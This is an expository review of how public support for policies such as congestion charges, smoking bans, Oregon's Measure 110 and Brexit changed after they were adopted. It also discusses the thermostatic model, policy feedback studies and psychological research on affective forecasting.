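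Comparisons between cities also suggest that having a charge increases support for it. In *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability*, Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues (2014) surveyed residents of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon in 2011, when only Stockholm had a charge. Leaving out the undecided, 68% supported a charge in Stockholm, compared with 36% in Helsinki and 32% in Lyon. Support in Stockholm before its trial had been about the same as in the other two cities. Differences in travel habits and political attitudes did not account for the gap. The odds of giving a more favourable answer were about a third as high for a Helsinki resident, and about a quarter as high for a Lyon resident, as for an otherwise similar Stockholm resident.

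Hess and Börjesson added Gothenburg to these three cities and found that broadly the same attitudes and interests shaped opinion in all four. But Hamilton and colleagues had asked people in Stockholm about abolishing their charge and people in Helsinki and Lyon about introducing one. The proposed schemes also differed, since Helsinki's would have charged by the kilometre and Lyon's a flat rate day and night. If status quo bias affects opinion, abolition is the right thing to ask about in Stockholm, but it remains unclear how much of the gap depends on the wording.

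### Norway, London and New York

In 1986, Bergen became the first city in Europe to charge drivers at a ring of toll booths around its centre, to pay for roads. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* cites a newspaper poll in which 13% favoured the ring beforehand and 54% opposed it. Within a year, 50% were in favour and 36.5% against. The researcher who reported these figures thought opinion had changed because the long queues people feared at the booths never formed and the authorities could point to new roads. Hårsman and Quigley report that support also rose in Oslo and Trondheim after they later introduced their own toll rings, but never reached a majority in either city.

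Thirty years later, Bergen was a clear exception. In February 2016 the city raised its rush-hour toll from 25 to 45 kroner and cut the toll at other times to 19. Delays fell more than planners had expected. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* compares two telephone surveys from just before the change with three from the following two years, each of at least 600 residents. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), average support was 3.85 before and 3.78 after, a difference that chance could easily explain.

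Neither of the main explanations fits this result well. If experienced benefits won people over, support should have risen as the queues shrank, and if people simply come to accept whatever is in place, two years should have been long enough. The study suggests that most residents had already taken sides during three decades of argument about tolls, so a new price schedule gave them little reason to reconsider. Average opinion was also close to neutral from the start, unlike in Stockholm, so there was less opposition to fade.

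Within Bergen, support rose most in the northern suburbs, where delays fell most, and dropped in the west, where drivers gained least. One would expect this pattern if benefits affect support, but the differences were small, and only the change in one small eastern borough was clearly larger than chance would explain.

London began charging in 2003, after adding 300 buses. Hess and Börjesson list London with Milan, Singapore and the Norwegian cities as places where support rose after tolls or charges began. Some researchers credit the mayor's consultations and election campaigns for the rise in London. If they are right, part of the rise came from persuasion rather than experience of the charge.

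New York's toll on driving into lower and central Manhattan began in January 2025. In a statewide Siena College poll in January 2019, 52% supported the idea, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019). Governor Kathy Hochul paused a planned $15 toll in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start. *Congestion pricing* (Brachfeld, 2024) reports that 45% of the state's voters approved of the pause and 23% opposed it. In December 2024, 29% supported Hochul's plan to start the toll at $9 and 51% opposed it.

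Opinion recovered somewhat once the toll was in force. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) reports that by May 2025, 39% of voters in the state supported it and 41% did not. The article cautions that Siena had changed the question, which now opened with the governor's statement that the toll was working. President Trump was also trying to end the toll, so some respondents may have been giving their opinion of him. Net support fell again in June, when Siena College (2025) found 37% for keeping the toll and 44% for eliminating it.

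These averages hide a difference between the city and its suburbs. In March 2025, voters in New York City favoured keeping the toll by 42% to 35%, while those in the nearby suburbs favoured ending it by 48% to 30%, according to NY1's *Congestion pricing disapproval falls, city voters approve* (2025). Siena did not poll commuters from New Jersey. The city's transport agency attributed the rise in support to experience, and a spokesman quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *Siena Poll* (2025) said residents now supported the programme because they wanted less gridlock, safer streets and less noise.

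Other polls show how much support depends on the wording of the question. TollRoadsNews' *Poll Shows Most New Yorkers Now Support Congestion Pricing* cites a Morning Consult survey in which 59% of the state's voters wanted Trump to let the programme continue. In March 2025, Quinnipiac University asked more simply whether people supported or opposed congestion pricing, and 41% were for it and 54% against. Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025), which reports these figures, presents them as progress since Siena's December poll. A better comparison is Quinnipiac's own 2018 poll, which found 42% for and 52% against, according to Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018). Opinion was almost the same two months into the toll as it had been in 2018.

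The toll has outlasted the attempts to stop it. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) describes the governor celebrating its first anniversary in January 2026. *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* (Kessler, 2026), written in September 2026 for a group that supports the toll, puts the rise in travel speeds inside the zone at 11% and says that polling flipped almost immediately. Opinion had flipped among city voters in Siena's March 2025 poll, but opponents still led statewide that June.

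### The cities that never found out

Almost everything known about opinion after a charge comes from cities that introduced one. Edinburgh held a vote before any charge began, and Hårsman and Quigley report that only about a quarter of the electorate approved. Greater Manchester's voters also rejected a proposed charge. Helsinki dropped its proposal when it became clear that a decisive majority opposed it. Nobody can know whether residents of these places would have changed their minds once a charge began.

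Leaving out the cities that rejected a charge could bias the evidence in either direction. Governments may go ahead mainly where congestion is bad and public transport is good, which makes a charge likely to work. If so, the cities that refused a charge would have seen less improvement, and perhaps less acceptance, had they introduced one. But a city may also refuse only because support is at the low point it seems to reach just before a charge begins. In that case, opinion in Edinburgh might have followed the same course as in Stockholm.

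Some congestion charges fail after they begin. In 1997 Lyon opened a new stretch of ring road with a toll that varied with traffic, and narrowed the alternative routes so that more drivers would have to use it. Hamilton and colleagues describe a boycott and weekly demonstrations at the toll barriers, some of which protesters destroyed. The city eventually took over the road and cut the toll drastically. A list of charges still running would omit Lyon and its residents' views of the toll after trying it.

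Gothenburg's voters rejected their congestion charge in a consultative referendum after it had begun. This is consistent with the two surveys, in which support had risen by 17 points but only to an even split. Gothenburg, Oslo and Trondheim show that opposition can weaken considerably without a majority coming to approve of the charge. A rise in support is much more common than a swing like Stockholm's, from two thirds against to two thirds in favour.

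Surveys before and after a charge also cannot show, on their own, that the charge caused a change in opinion. In Stockholm, the share of positive newspaper articles rose from 3% to 42% during the trial, and the region added 197 buses and 14 express bus lines. Afterwards, the main opposing parties took over the policy and promised to spend the revenue on a motorway. Any of these changes might have increased support.

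A control city would help account for influences that reach beyond the city introducing the charge. If support rises by 17 points in a city that introduces a charge and by 5 points over the same year in a similar city without one, the estimated effect of introducing the charge is 12 points. None of the studies here has such a comparison, because Hamilton and colleagues surveyed Helsinki and Lyon only once. The 12 points would still include the effects of local politics and extra buses as well as the charge itself, and the comparison would not show whether people had noticed benefits or just become used to paying.

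### What a trial before the vote achieves

Stockholm's trial let voters judge congestion charges from experience as well as from forecasts. Hårsman and Quigley compared the referendum results with estimates of how much time and money commuters in 339 parts of the city had gained or lost. Where the average trip was a minute faster, the yes vote was about 7 percentage points higher, other things being equal. Each extra krona in average cost per trip lowered it by about 1.7 points. Party loyalty also mattered a great deal, but voters were not judging only the politicians who had broken their promise.

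The pattern shows that the final vote reflected effects that residents could observe by then. The city had also published a 128-page report on the trial's results some months before the vote. The pattern does not explain why opinion had shifted since 2005, because people who stood to gain might have been more favourable all along, and Eliasson's surveys show such differences at every stage.

A trial also limits the damage if the plan is bad, because the charge can be switched off. Stockholm did this, and traffic returned most of the way to its old level, remaining 5% to 10% lower over the following year. Börjesson and colleagues suggest that some drivers had found alternatives that suited them better. Opponents could accept the trial's result because they expected to win the vote, and once they had promised to respect it, they could not easily go back on their word. The result gave the charge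 a legitimacy it had lacked.

But a trial can change the opinions it is meant to measure. If status quo bias explains most of the change in Gothenburg, a few months of charging will shift opinion towards the charge even if it brings residents no more than they had expected. Stockholm's vote is a slightly harder test of this explanation, because the charge had ended weeks earlier and the roads were free again. A majority still voted to restore it. Voters attached only to whatever was in force that day would have voted against the charge, so either the trial had a more lasting effect on its supporters' reference point or they had other reasons for wanting the charge back.

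## Other laws and votes that people changed their minds about

Many countries banned smoking in bars and restaurants in the 2000s, and support for the bans grew after they took effect, much as it did for Stockholm's congestion charge. The surveys on smoking bans are better than those on Stockholm's charge because researchers interviewed many of the same people before and after. But voters have also turned against plans they had approved, including Oregon's decriminalisation of drugs and Britain's exit from the European Union.

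### Smoking bans

France banned smoking in workplaces and many public buildings in February 2007, and in bars, cafés and restaurants in January 2008. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* (Fong, Craig and colleagues, 2013) reports on telephone interviews with about 1,700 smokers and 500 non-smokers just before the first ban, and on further rounds in the autumns of 2008 and 2012. Each time, interviewers asked whether people supported or opposed a total ban in bars and in restaurants.

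| In favour of a total ban | Winter 2006–07 | Autumn 2008 | Autumn 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In bars, smokers | 29% | 61% | 77% |
| In bars, non-smokers | 62% | 82% | 88% |
| In restaurants, smokers | 53% | 77% | 88% |
| In restaurants, non-smokers | 80% | 90% | 94% |

Most of this rise came from people changing their minds. In each later round, the researchers reached more than 70% of the people from the round before and recruited new respondents to replace the rest. The smokers' group still included people who had since quit, and by 2012 they made up about 17% of it. Even if every quitter supported the ban in bars, about 73% of those still smoking must have supported it.

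Irish smokers changed their minds even faster. *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support* describes a survey of 769 smokers in Ireland and, for comparison, 416 in the UK, in the winters before and after Ireland's smoking ban of March 2004. Among the Irish smokers, support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants.

Part of such a rise may be a trend that began before the law. Public support for smoke-free bars in New Zealand almost doubled between 2001 and 2005, according to *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand*, although the ban began only in December 2004. Support was 56% the month before the ban and 69% the following April. The doubling implies that support rose roughly 20 points in the three or so years before the ban. It then rose 13 points in five months, compared with the two or three points expected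 at the earlier pace.

*Correlates of the support for smoke-free policies among smokers* reports on smokers in six European countries in 2016. Overall, 51% supported a complete smoking ban in pubs and bars, but support was only 32% in Germany and 31% in Greece.

### Oregon's Measure 110

In November 2020, Oregon's voters approved Measure 110, which replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs such as heroin with a fine of at most $100. It also put cannabis taxes towards drug treatment. *Oregonians support ending drug decriminalization amid rising overdoses, 'radicalized social justice movement'* (Dillon, 2023) reports that 58% voted for the measure and that 56% supported a complete repeal in August 2023. In 2024 the state legislature made possession a crime again.

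The 56% comes from an Emerson College poll of 1,000 registered voters. The pollsters offered a choice between full repeal and leaving the measure in place, according to National Review. An organisation with a history of opposing decriminalisation commissioned the poll, as Parfitt and Weekley point out. In an earlier poll, Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, asked whether to keep the measure or to repeal it and defund the related addiction services. Given that choice, 85% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 33% of Republicans wanted to keep the measure, according to Philomath News.

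Many voters seem to have liked the measure's funding for treatment but disliked its removal of criminal penalties. In an April 2023 survey of 500 Oregon voters, a clear majority favoured bringing back criminal penalties while continuing to fund treatment (DHM Research, 2023). In the same survey, 65% said the measure had made drug addiction and overdoses worse, and 5% said it had made them better. The answers on homelessness and crime were similar.

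None of these polls followed the same people from 2020 onwards, but a changed electorate can hardly explain the reversal. If 56% wanted repeal, at most 44% wanted to keep the measure, 14 points below its share of the vote. Turnover alone could produce that drop only if opponents had replaced supporters making up 14% of the electorate in under three years. New voters would also have shifted opinion toward the measure, since only 37% of voters under 30 told DHM Research that it had been bad for Oregon, compared with 60% of those 65 and over. The 2020 figure covers only people who cast a ballot, while Emerson polled registered voters, so the true change may be somewhat larger or smaller.

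Some officials argued that voters had never really approved of the measure. OPB's *Marion County joins growing list calling for Measure 110 repeal* (2023) quotes a commissioner of a county where about 54% had voted yes: "I strongly believe they didn't know what they were voting for." She offered no evidence, and the county heard no testimony from supporters of decriminalisation. Voters may instead have understood the measure but mispredicted its results.

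Oregon voters may also have misjudged the results afterwards. Fentanyl, a cheap and very powerful opioid, spread through the state in the same years. Voters could see that more people were dying of overdoses, but not how many would have died under the old law, so their regret, though real, is poor evidence of the measure's effects.

### Brexit

In June 2016 the UK voted by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union. The polling company YouGov has since asked regularly whether, in hindsight, Britain was right or wrong to leave. In August 2016, 46% said right and 42% said wrong. By late 2020 the figures were 38% and 50%, according to Full Fact's *Daily Mirror misrepresents research on public support for Brexit*. In June 2026 they were 30% and 57%, according to YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit, 10 years since the referendum?*. Another polling company, Ipsos, asked a similar question in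 April 2026 and found 31% and 54%, according to What UK Thinks' *Do you think that the UK’s decision to leave the European Union*.

About half of this swing came before anyone had lived with the results. The UK formally left in January 2020 but followed most EU rules until the end of that year. Peter Kellner writes in *Brexit is less popular than ever* that "wrong" had pulled ahead by early 2018. People who changed their answer then were revising their prediction of how Brexit would turn out. Few of them can have been Leave voters, because few Leave voters called Brexit a mistake until 2021, according to Kellner's *An anti-Brexit majority of eight million*.

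The electorate also changed. Older people had mostly voted to leave and younger people to remain, and each year some older voters die and some younger people reach voting age. *Will support for Brexit become extinct?* (Frese, Harkonen and Hix, 2022) attributes about 35% of the decline in support since 2016 to this replacement, based on an estimate of how far support would have fallen if each generation's views had stayed constant and only its share of the electorate had changed.

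Kellner's estimates for 2025, in Encompass' *The UK and closer ties with the EU*, lead to almost the same figure. Leave won by 1.3 million votes. Deaths and new voters alone would turn that into a 2.1 million lead for the other side, a swing of 3.4 million. In addition, 4.1 million Leave voters would now vote to rejoin and 1.1 million Remain voters would now vote to stay out. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the net 3 million switches move the lead by 6 million. Replacement therefore accounts for 3.4 of 9.4 million, or 36%. Both estimates rely on YouGov's polls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate polls.

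Kellner's calculation leaves out people who could have voted in 2016 but did not. *Five Years On* (Curtice, 2025) reports a January 2025 poll in which 54% of those who had not voted in 2016, some because they were too young, would vote to rejoin the EU and 24% would vote to stay out. Respondents also described what effects they thought Brexit had had, so Curtice could compare Leave voters who thought it had done harm with those who did not.

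| What a Leave voter thinks of Brexit's effect | Would vote to stay out, if they see this effect | Would vote to stay out, if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Britain has more control over its affairs | 78% | 34% |
| The economy is worse | 44% | 75% |
| The cost of living crisis is worse | 54% | 74% |
| The health service is worse | 53% | 72% |
| Immigration is higher | 61% | 68% |

Many Leave voters had expected immigration to fall and now think that Brexit raised it. Surprisingly, this disappointment is associated with only a small loss of support for Brexit. The table can't show whether voters began to blame Brexit for problems before or after their support fell. A Leave voter who lost faith in Brexit for some other reason might then start to blame it for high prices.

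Kellner (2026) stresses in *A change of heart* that regretting the vote is also different from wanting to undo it. In September 2026, YouGov (2026) found 59% in favour of rejoining the EU and 32% against, with 27% of Leave voters in favour. But Britain might not get back the opt-outs that let it keep its own currency and border checks. When YouGov mentioned this in its June survey, support fell from 55% to 35%, and 43% were opposed. People can therefore regret the vote but still oppose rejoining without the opt-outs.

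### The public as a thermostat

People may also ask for less of a policy when nothing has gone wrong with it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that the public behaves like a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. In its simplest form, the model is

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of a policy that a person wants, P is the amount in force, and R is the person's demand for more. Suppose someone wants the government to spend 100 on defence and it spends 80. R is 20, so they tell a pollster that it should spend more. If the government then raises spending to 120, R becomes −20 and they ask for less, although they have wanted 100 all along.

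The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010) quotes Wlezien's finding from American data that "the public adjusts its preferences for more spending downward when appropriations increase". Demand for more spending rises after cuts. This pattern depends on enough people noticing what the government is doing. Stuart Soroka, who developed the theory further with Wlezien, accepts in Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* that many people know little about politics, but argues that the public as a whole often responds sensibly to changes in policy, citing defence spending and the tax cuts under President George W. Bush.

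Status quo bias would change P* itself. A person who is fully attached to the status quo wants 80 when the government spends 80 and 120 when it spends 120, so R is always zero. Cases in which a government goes further than people wanted would help tell the two theories apart. The thermostatic model predicts calls for a partial reversal, while status quo bias predicts that people will accept the new policy.

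Neither theory fits all three cases. If French smokers' wishes had been fixed, as in the thermostatic model, their answers to a question about a total ban should not have changed. Status quo bias fits them better, though they may also have found the ban less of a nuisance than they expected. Status quo bias fits Brexit poorly, because YouGov's figures show that support rose again after the UK left in January 2020 and when the new rules began a year later, but neither rise lasted.

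Oregon's case looks more like a thermostat. Voters who wanted milder drug laws got very mild ones, and many then wanted some of the penalties back. But the description they had voted on clearly stated that the penalties would be removed, so the model does not explain why they approved more than they wanted. They may have misjudged what they would see on the streets under the new law. Or the fentanyl crisis may have made them want stricter laws than before, in which case P* did move.

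A fall in demand for more spending doesn't necessarily mean that people regret the increase. If someone wants defence spending of 100 and the government raises it from 80 to 100, they stop asking for more because they have what they wanted. A pollster who asks whether they want more, less or the same will record a drop in demand, while one who asks whether the increase was right will record approval. The surveys on smoking, drugs and Brexit mostly asked the second kind of question, so their results can't simply be combined with those of studies on spending.

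### Reviews of policy feedback

In political science, policy feedback means the effects of an existing policy on people's attitudes and political behaviour. Feedback is positive if the policy increases support for itself and negative if it reduces that support, as in the thermostatic model. *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen, 2018) collected 578 estimates of such effects from 65 published studies, mostly on welfare, health and education.

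The effects were generally small. Across the 94 estimates that Larsen could put on a common scale, a difference of one standard deviation in exposure to a policy went with an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations in attitudes or behaviour. In a simple comparison of two measures, that would account for less than 2% of the variation between people. More than half of the estimates that Larsen could test were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Effects on political participation, such as voting, were larger than effects on general political attitudes.

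Among the 382 estimates to which Larsen could assign a direction, more showed social policies raising support for social policy than lowering it, but a large share showed no effect. On this evidence, support for a policy is somewhat more likely to rise than to fall once it is in force, and often it hardly changes.

The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. Most of them surveyed people only once and compared people living under different policies, so they did not observe anyone before and after a change. Larsen also left out studies that track a whole country's average opinion, the usual way to test the thermostatic model, so his count probably understates negative feedback. He included only published work, and journals tend to publish clear effects more readily, which would make the average of 0.13 too high. As with congestion charges, researchers can mostly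 study only the policies that governments adopted and kept.

Positive and negative feedback can also occur together. Larsen notes that researchers usually look for negative feedback over short periods and positive feedback over long ones. A pension increase might reduce demand for further increases the next year but still create a generation of pensioners who defend it. In *Positive Returns and Equilibrium*, Breznau (2017) modeled both processes together, with opinion and social policy influencing each other. Most earlier research had looked at only one direction at a time.

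Opinion shifted far more on smoking bans than was typical in Larsen's review. One likely reason is that a smoking ban changes every bar in the country on the same day, while many feedback studies compare modest differences in benefits. Researchers also tend to write about cases where opinion moved a lot.

### What decides the direction

People can come to accept a policy even when it restricts them. In France, smokers' support for the smoking ban in bars rose by 48 points, compared with 25 for non-smokers. Non-smokers' support had less room to rise, but Fong and colleagues found that the gap between the groups narrowed significantly even in relative terms. For the ban in restaurants, the relative change was not statistically significant.

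Larsen compared studies of people who had direct experience of a policy, such as receiving a benefit, with studies of people who only lived under it, and found effects of about the same size. Few of the studies followed individuals as their experience changed, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

A good guess is that a policy wins people over when its benefits are easy to see. Before the French ban, 97% of smokers who had been to a bar had noticed people smoking inside on their last visit, and by autumn 2008 only 4% had. In Oregon, most voters thought the problems around them had grown. But the two laws differ in almost every other way, and neither set of surveys tested whether seeing the benefit changed people's minds. Larsen complains in *The psychological underpinnings of policy feedback effects* that research on why policies affect opinion has made little progress since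 2012.

The evidence is mixed on whether people withdraw their support when a policy falls short of what was described. When the research group More in Common asked Britons in April 2026 what had gone wrong with Brexit, 46% said that it could have worked well but politicians had handled it badly, and 37% said that it was never going to work, according to What UK Thinks' *Was Brexit never going to work* (2026). Leave voters have a reason to prefer the first answer, because it blames somebody else. A better test comes from the years before the UK left, when 81% of voters thought that the government was handling the process badly. *Concern about the economic consequences of Brexit*, by Curtice, found that this view did little to change Leave voters' minds, whereas worries about the economy did. Together with the weak effect of immigration, this suggests that a broken promise reduces support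 for a policy only when it concerns something that people would change their vote over, although the inference rests on correlations in a single country.

Bad luck may also matter. Measure 110 coincided with the spread of fentanyl, and Brexit with a pandemic and a sharp rise in prices. If people blame new policies for whatever happens next, a policy's later popularity depends partly on when it starts. As with congestion charges, testing this would require comparing places that had the policy with similar places that did not.

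## Predicted and actual feelings about life events

Surveys on road charges, smoking bans and Brexit recorded what people thought of a policy, but rarely how they had expected to feel once they lived with it. Psychologists have measured people's predictions of how they will feel after an event, called affective forecasts, mostly for personal events such as losing a job or ending a relationship. In a typical study, people imagine the event and rate how happy they will be some time afterwards. When that much time has passed since the actual event, people rate how happy they are, and the difference between the two ratings is the error.

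People who refuse a plan because they expect its results to make them miserable are relying on a forecast like this. If they overestimate how long bad events will hurt, they will turn down some plans that they would have come to accept.

### Tenure, dormitories and photographs

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, studied academic tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse after a trial period. They surveyed assistant professors at the University of Texas who had not yet faced the decision, and others whose cases the university had decided in the previous ten years. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group predicted how happy they would be in the years after getting or not getting tenure, and the second reported how happy they were.

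| Average happiness | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| First five years, with tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| First five years, without tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years six to ten, with tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Years six to ten, without tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The reported difference was about 0.5 points, small enough to be due to chance. Their forecasts for the later years were accurate, so they knew they would get over a refusal but overestimated how long it would take.

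Only seven people in the sample had been refused tenure in the past five years, so the real difference could easily have been three times as large as the reported one. The predictions and the reports also came from different people. Those who would have been most upset by a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, in which case the people who were refused would tend to be those who minded less.

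To rule out this kind of self-selection, Gilbert and colleagues followed the same people through an election. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in Texas in 1994 and reached 25 of them by telephone a month after George W. Bush had won the race for governor. Supporters of his opponent had predicted a happiness of 4.07 if Bush won but reported 5.33. Their opinion of Bush also improved. On a scale from 1 (awful governor) to 7 (fantastic governor), they rated him 2.93 on election day and expected to rate him the same if he won, but a month later they rated him 3.60. This change resembles later acceptance, but it happened before Bush took office, so his record as governor cannot explain it.

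A housing lottery provided a fairer test than tenure because students were assigned to dormitories at random. In a study published in 2003, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert asked students before the draw how happy they would be a year later in a desirable or an undesirable building. The students expected a large difference, but a year later the two groups were about equally happy. They had given too much weight to the building and its location, and too little to the people they would live with, who mattered a great deal in any dormitory. Levine, Lench and colleagues calculate in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that the students overestimated the dormitory's effect on their happiness by about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider a large error.

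People can also mispredict how the terms of a choice will affect them. In a study reported in *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), Harvard students took a short photography course, printed two of their pictures, and gave one up. Some could swap the prints within the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. A few days later, students who could not swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other one, than students who still could. A separate group, who only predicted their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

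The comparison of actual feelings included only 25 students, and those facing a final choice may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore repeated the experiment with art posters, and waited until people had chosen a poster to tell them whether they could swap it. Again, only the people who could not swap came to like their poster more. The researchers then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66% picked the version that allowed a swap, even though it had left participants less satisfied.

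Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that the chance to swap is still worth having when a choice might turn out very badly. But only one student in the photography study asked to exchange a print, and for the others the option seems to have done little except make them doubt their choice. If the same happens with public policy, a trial like Stockholm's, which voters knew they could end, may win over fewer people than a permanent charge would. This is a guess based on studies of prints and posters, but it conflicts with the concern that trials exaggerate how far people will come to accept a policy.

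### Attention and adjustment

Gilbert and colleagues list six reasons why people might overestimate how long their feelings will last. Some are simple, such as picturing the wrong event. Two of the six have received most of the attention since.

One reason people mispredict their feelings is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe as overestimating how much one will think about an event and underestimating how much one will think about other things. A football fan imagining a victory thinks about the game and forgets next week's deadlines. In an earlier experiment, Wilson and others tested this by asking some fans to write down how much time they would spend on classes, meals and friends in the days after a game. Levine and colleagues report that these fans made less extreme forecasts of how they would feel.

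The other is immune neglect. People are good at making the best of bad news. They find fault with whoever delivered it, discover advantages in their situation, or decide that they never wanted the alternative. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits a psychological immune system, and argue that people overlook it when they predict their feelings. In one of their experiments, students received an unflattering personality assessment, supposedly from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. The computer's assessment upset students less, since it was easier to dismiss. Students who only imagined being assessed expected to be equally upset by both.

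Focalism should lead people to overestimate both joy and misery, whereas immune neglect should lead them to overestimate only misery. The early studies fit immune neglect better. In the tenure study, the election study and a study of romantic relationships, people clearly overestimated how long bad events would affect them, but hardly overestimated the effect of good ones. In the relationship study, students who had never been through a breakup predicted that their happiness two months after one would be 3.89, while students who had recently been through one reported 5.42. Single students, by contrast, correctly predicted how happy they would be in a relationship. Gilbert and colleagues note that the difference may instead arise because losing a partner or a job is a bigger event than gaining one.

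Kermer, Driver-Linn, Wilson and Gilbert published two gambling experiments in 2006 in which people expected a loss to affect them more than a gain of the same size. When they gambled, losses affected them less than they had predicted. If drivers who count losses double are like these gamblers, part of the extra weight they give to a road charge beforehand is a forecasting mistake.

### How the wording of questions affects the error

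Levine and colleagues argue that much of the apparent error comes from the way researchers ask about feelings. In most studies, people imagine an event and then predict how happy they will be "in general". Later they report how happy they are in general, and nobody mentions the event. People who have just been thinking about a lost election may take the first question to mean "How will you feel about the result?", in which case they are answering two different questions.

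To test this, Levine and colleagues questioned 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Beforehand, students' forecasts did not depend on whether the question was about their feelings in general or about a victory by Barack Obama. His supporters predicted a happiness of 7.43 out of 9 for the first question and 7.50 for the second. After he won, the wording made a large difference. Among students who reported how happy they were in general, supporters of his opponent, John McCain, were much less unhappy than they had predicted (by 1.44 standard deviations). Among students who reported how they felt about Obama's victory, McCain supporters were almost exactly as unhappy as predicted, and Obama supporters were slightly happier than predicted.

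In a follow-up, Levine and colleagues asked students to predict their feelings about a future election and then explain how they had understood the question. At least 75% of those asked about their general feelings thought the question meant how they would feel when they had the election in mind. Clarifying the question made forecasts milder. Under the usual wording, students predicted that their happiness after a disappointing exam grade would be 4.33 out of 9. When the researchers first asked separately how they would feel about the grade, the forecast of their general happiness rose to 5.14.

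Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. On average, people overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.55 standard deviations, but the error depended on what researchers asked afterwards and when they asked it.

| Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Asked immediately after the event | Asked later |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
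| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 was clearly different from zero.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the analysis left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and mixed in experiments designed to make the error disappear. When they recalculated two of the figures, the overestimate of feelings about an event rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for studies in which researchers asked later, and from −0.01 to 0.50 for those in which they asked immediately.

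Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, objected that Wilson and Gilbert had reclassified individual studies without applying a consistent rule. They added an experiment on timing. One group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other groups read the whole article. Those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, not reliably different from the forecast. Those who first answered two questions about the quality of the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

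People can therefore predict their first reaction almost correctly and still be badly wrong about how they will feel two minutes later. This weakens the claim that people misjudge how strongly an event will affect them, but it supports the claim that they overlook how quickly their attention will move on. Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. They disagree about feelings towards the event itself, which few studies have measured, and the average result depends heavily on how those studies are classified.

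Endorsing a plan afterward is more like having a feeling about a particular event than like being happy in general. Voters in a referendum say whether they want the congestion charge, and someone who hates it can still be happy that day. If Levine and colleagues are right, people should predict how they will later judge a plan better than the tenure study suggests. The Texas voters are a counterexample, since they mispredicted their opinion of Bush himself, but there were only 15 of them.

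Other researchers have found forecasting errors of varying size. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) repeated the work on relationships in three studies, one of which followed the same people over time, and found that forecasts were generally inaccurate. People who worry a lot about being abandoned were less happy in a new relationship than others, but did not predict this. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, used a panel survey in which people regularly predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives in five years. Home buyers became more satisfied after moving, but overestimated the long-term gain. Many would presumably still buy again.

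By contrast, Dore et al. (2016), a ten-year study of Americans' feelings about the attacks of September 11, 2001, found that participants predicted very accurately how strong their negative feelings about the attacks would be one, two and seven years later. They already knew how the attacks made them feel when they made the forecasts, a great advantage over someone judging a plan from its description.

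### Putting the options in the right order

A person can wrongly predict how they will feel about every plan and still choose the best one. Suppose someone expects to rate three flats 9, 7 and 3 out of 10, but would actually rate them 7, 6 and 5 after living in them. All three forecasts are wrong, but they rank the flats correctly, so if the flats cost the same, the person will still choose the best one.

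Exaggerated forecasts do harm when the better option requires a greater sacrifice. Suppose someone expects to be 6 points happier in the best flat than in the worst, but the extra rent would mean giving up things worth 4 points. The best flat seems worth the extra money, but the real difference is only 2 points. An assistant professor deciding how many years of weekends to spend on getting tenure faces the same problem if the difference in happiness between getting tenure and being denied it is 0.5 points instead of the predicted 2.5.

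Most studies measured how far off people's predictions were and did not ask people to rank options. Samuel Gosling and Michael Tyler Mathieu reanalyzed raw data from earlier studies to test a different kind of accuracy, whether people who predict more happiness than others later report more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* quotes Gosling's conclusion that "we're not as hopeless" as the literature suggests. Levine and colleagues report that the average correlation between predicted and actual feelings in the reanalysis was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

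In the Obama election study, the correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.30 for feelings in general and 0.89 for feelings about the result. The second figure is high partly because it combines supporters of both candidates. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 and McCain's about 3, so people could make a fairly accurate forecast just by knowing which candidate they preferred.

These correlations also measure how well predictions rank people, but someone choosing between plans needs to rank their own options. Someone might predict more happiness than their neighbours do from every flat in town, and be wrong each time, but still know which flat they would like best.

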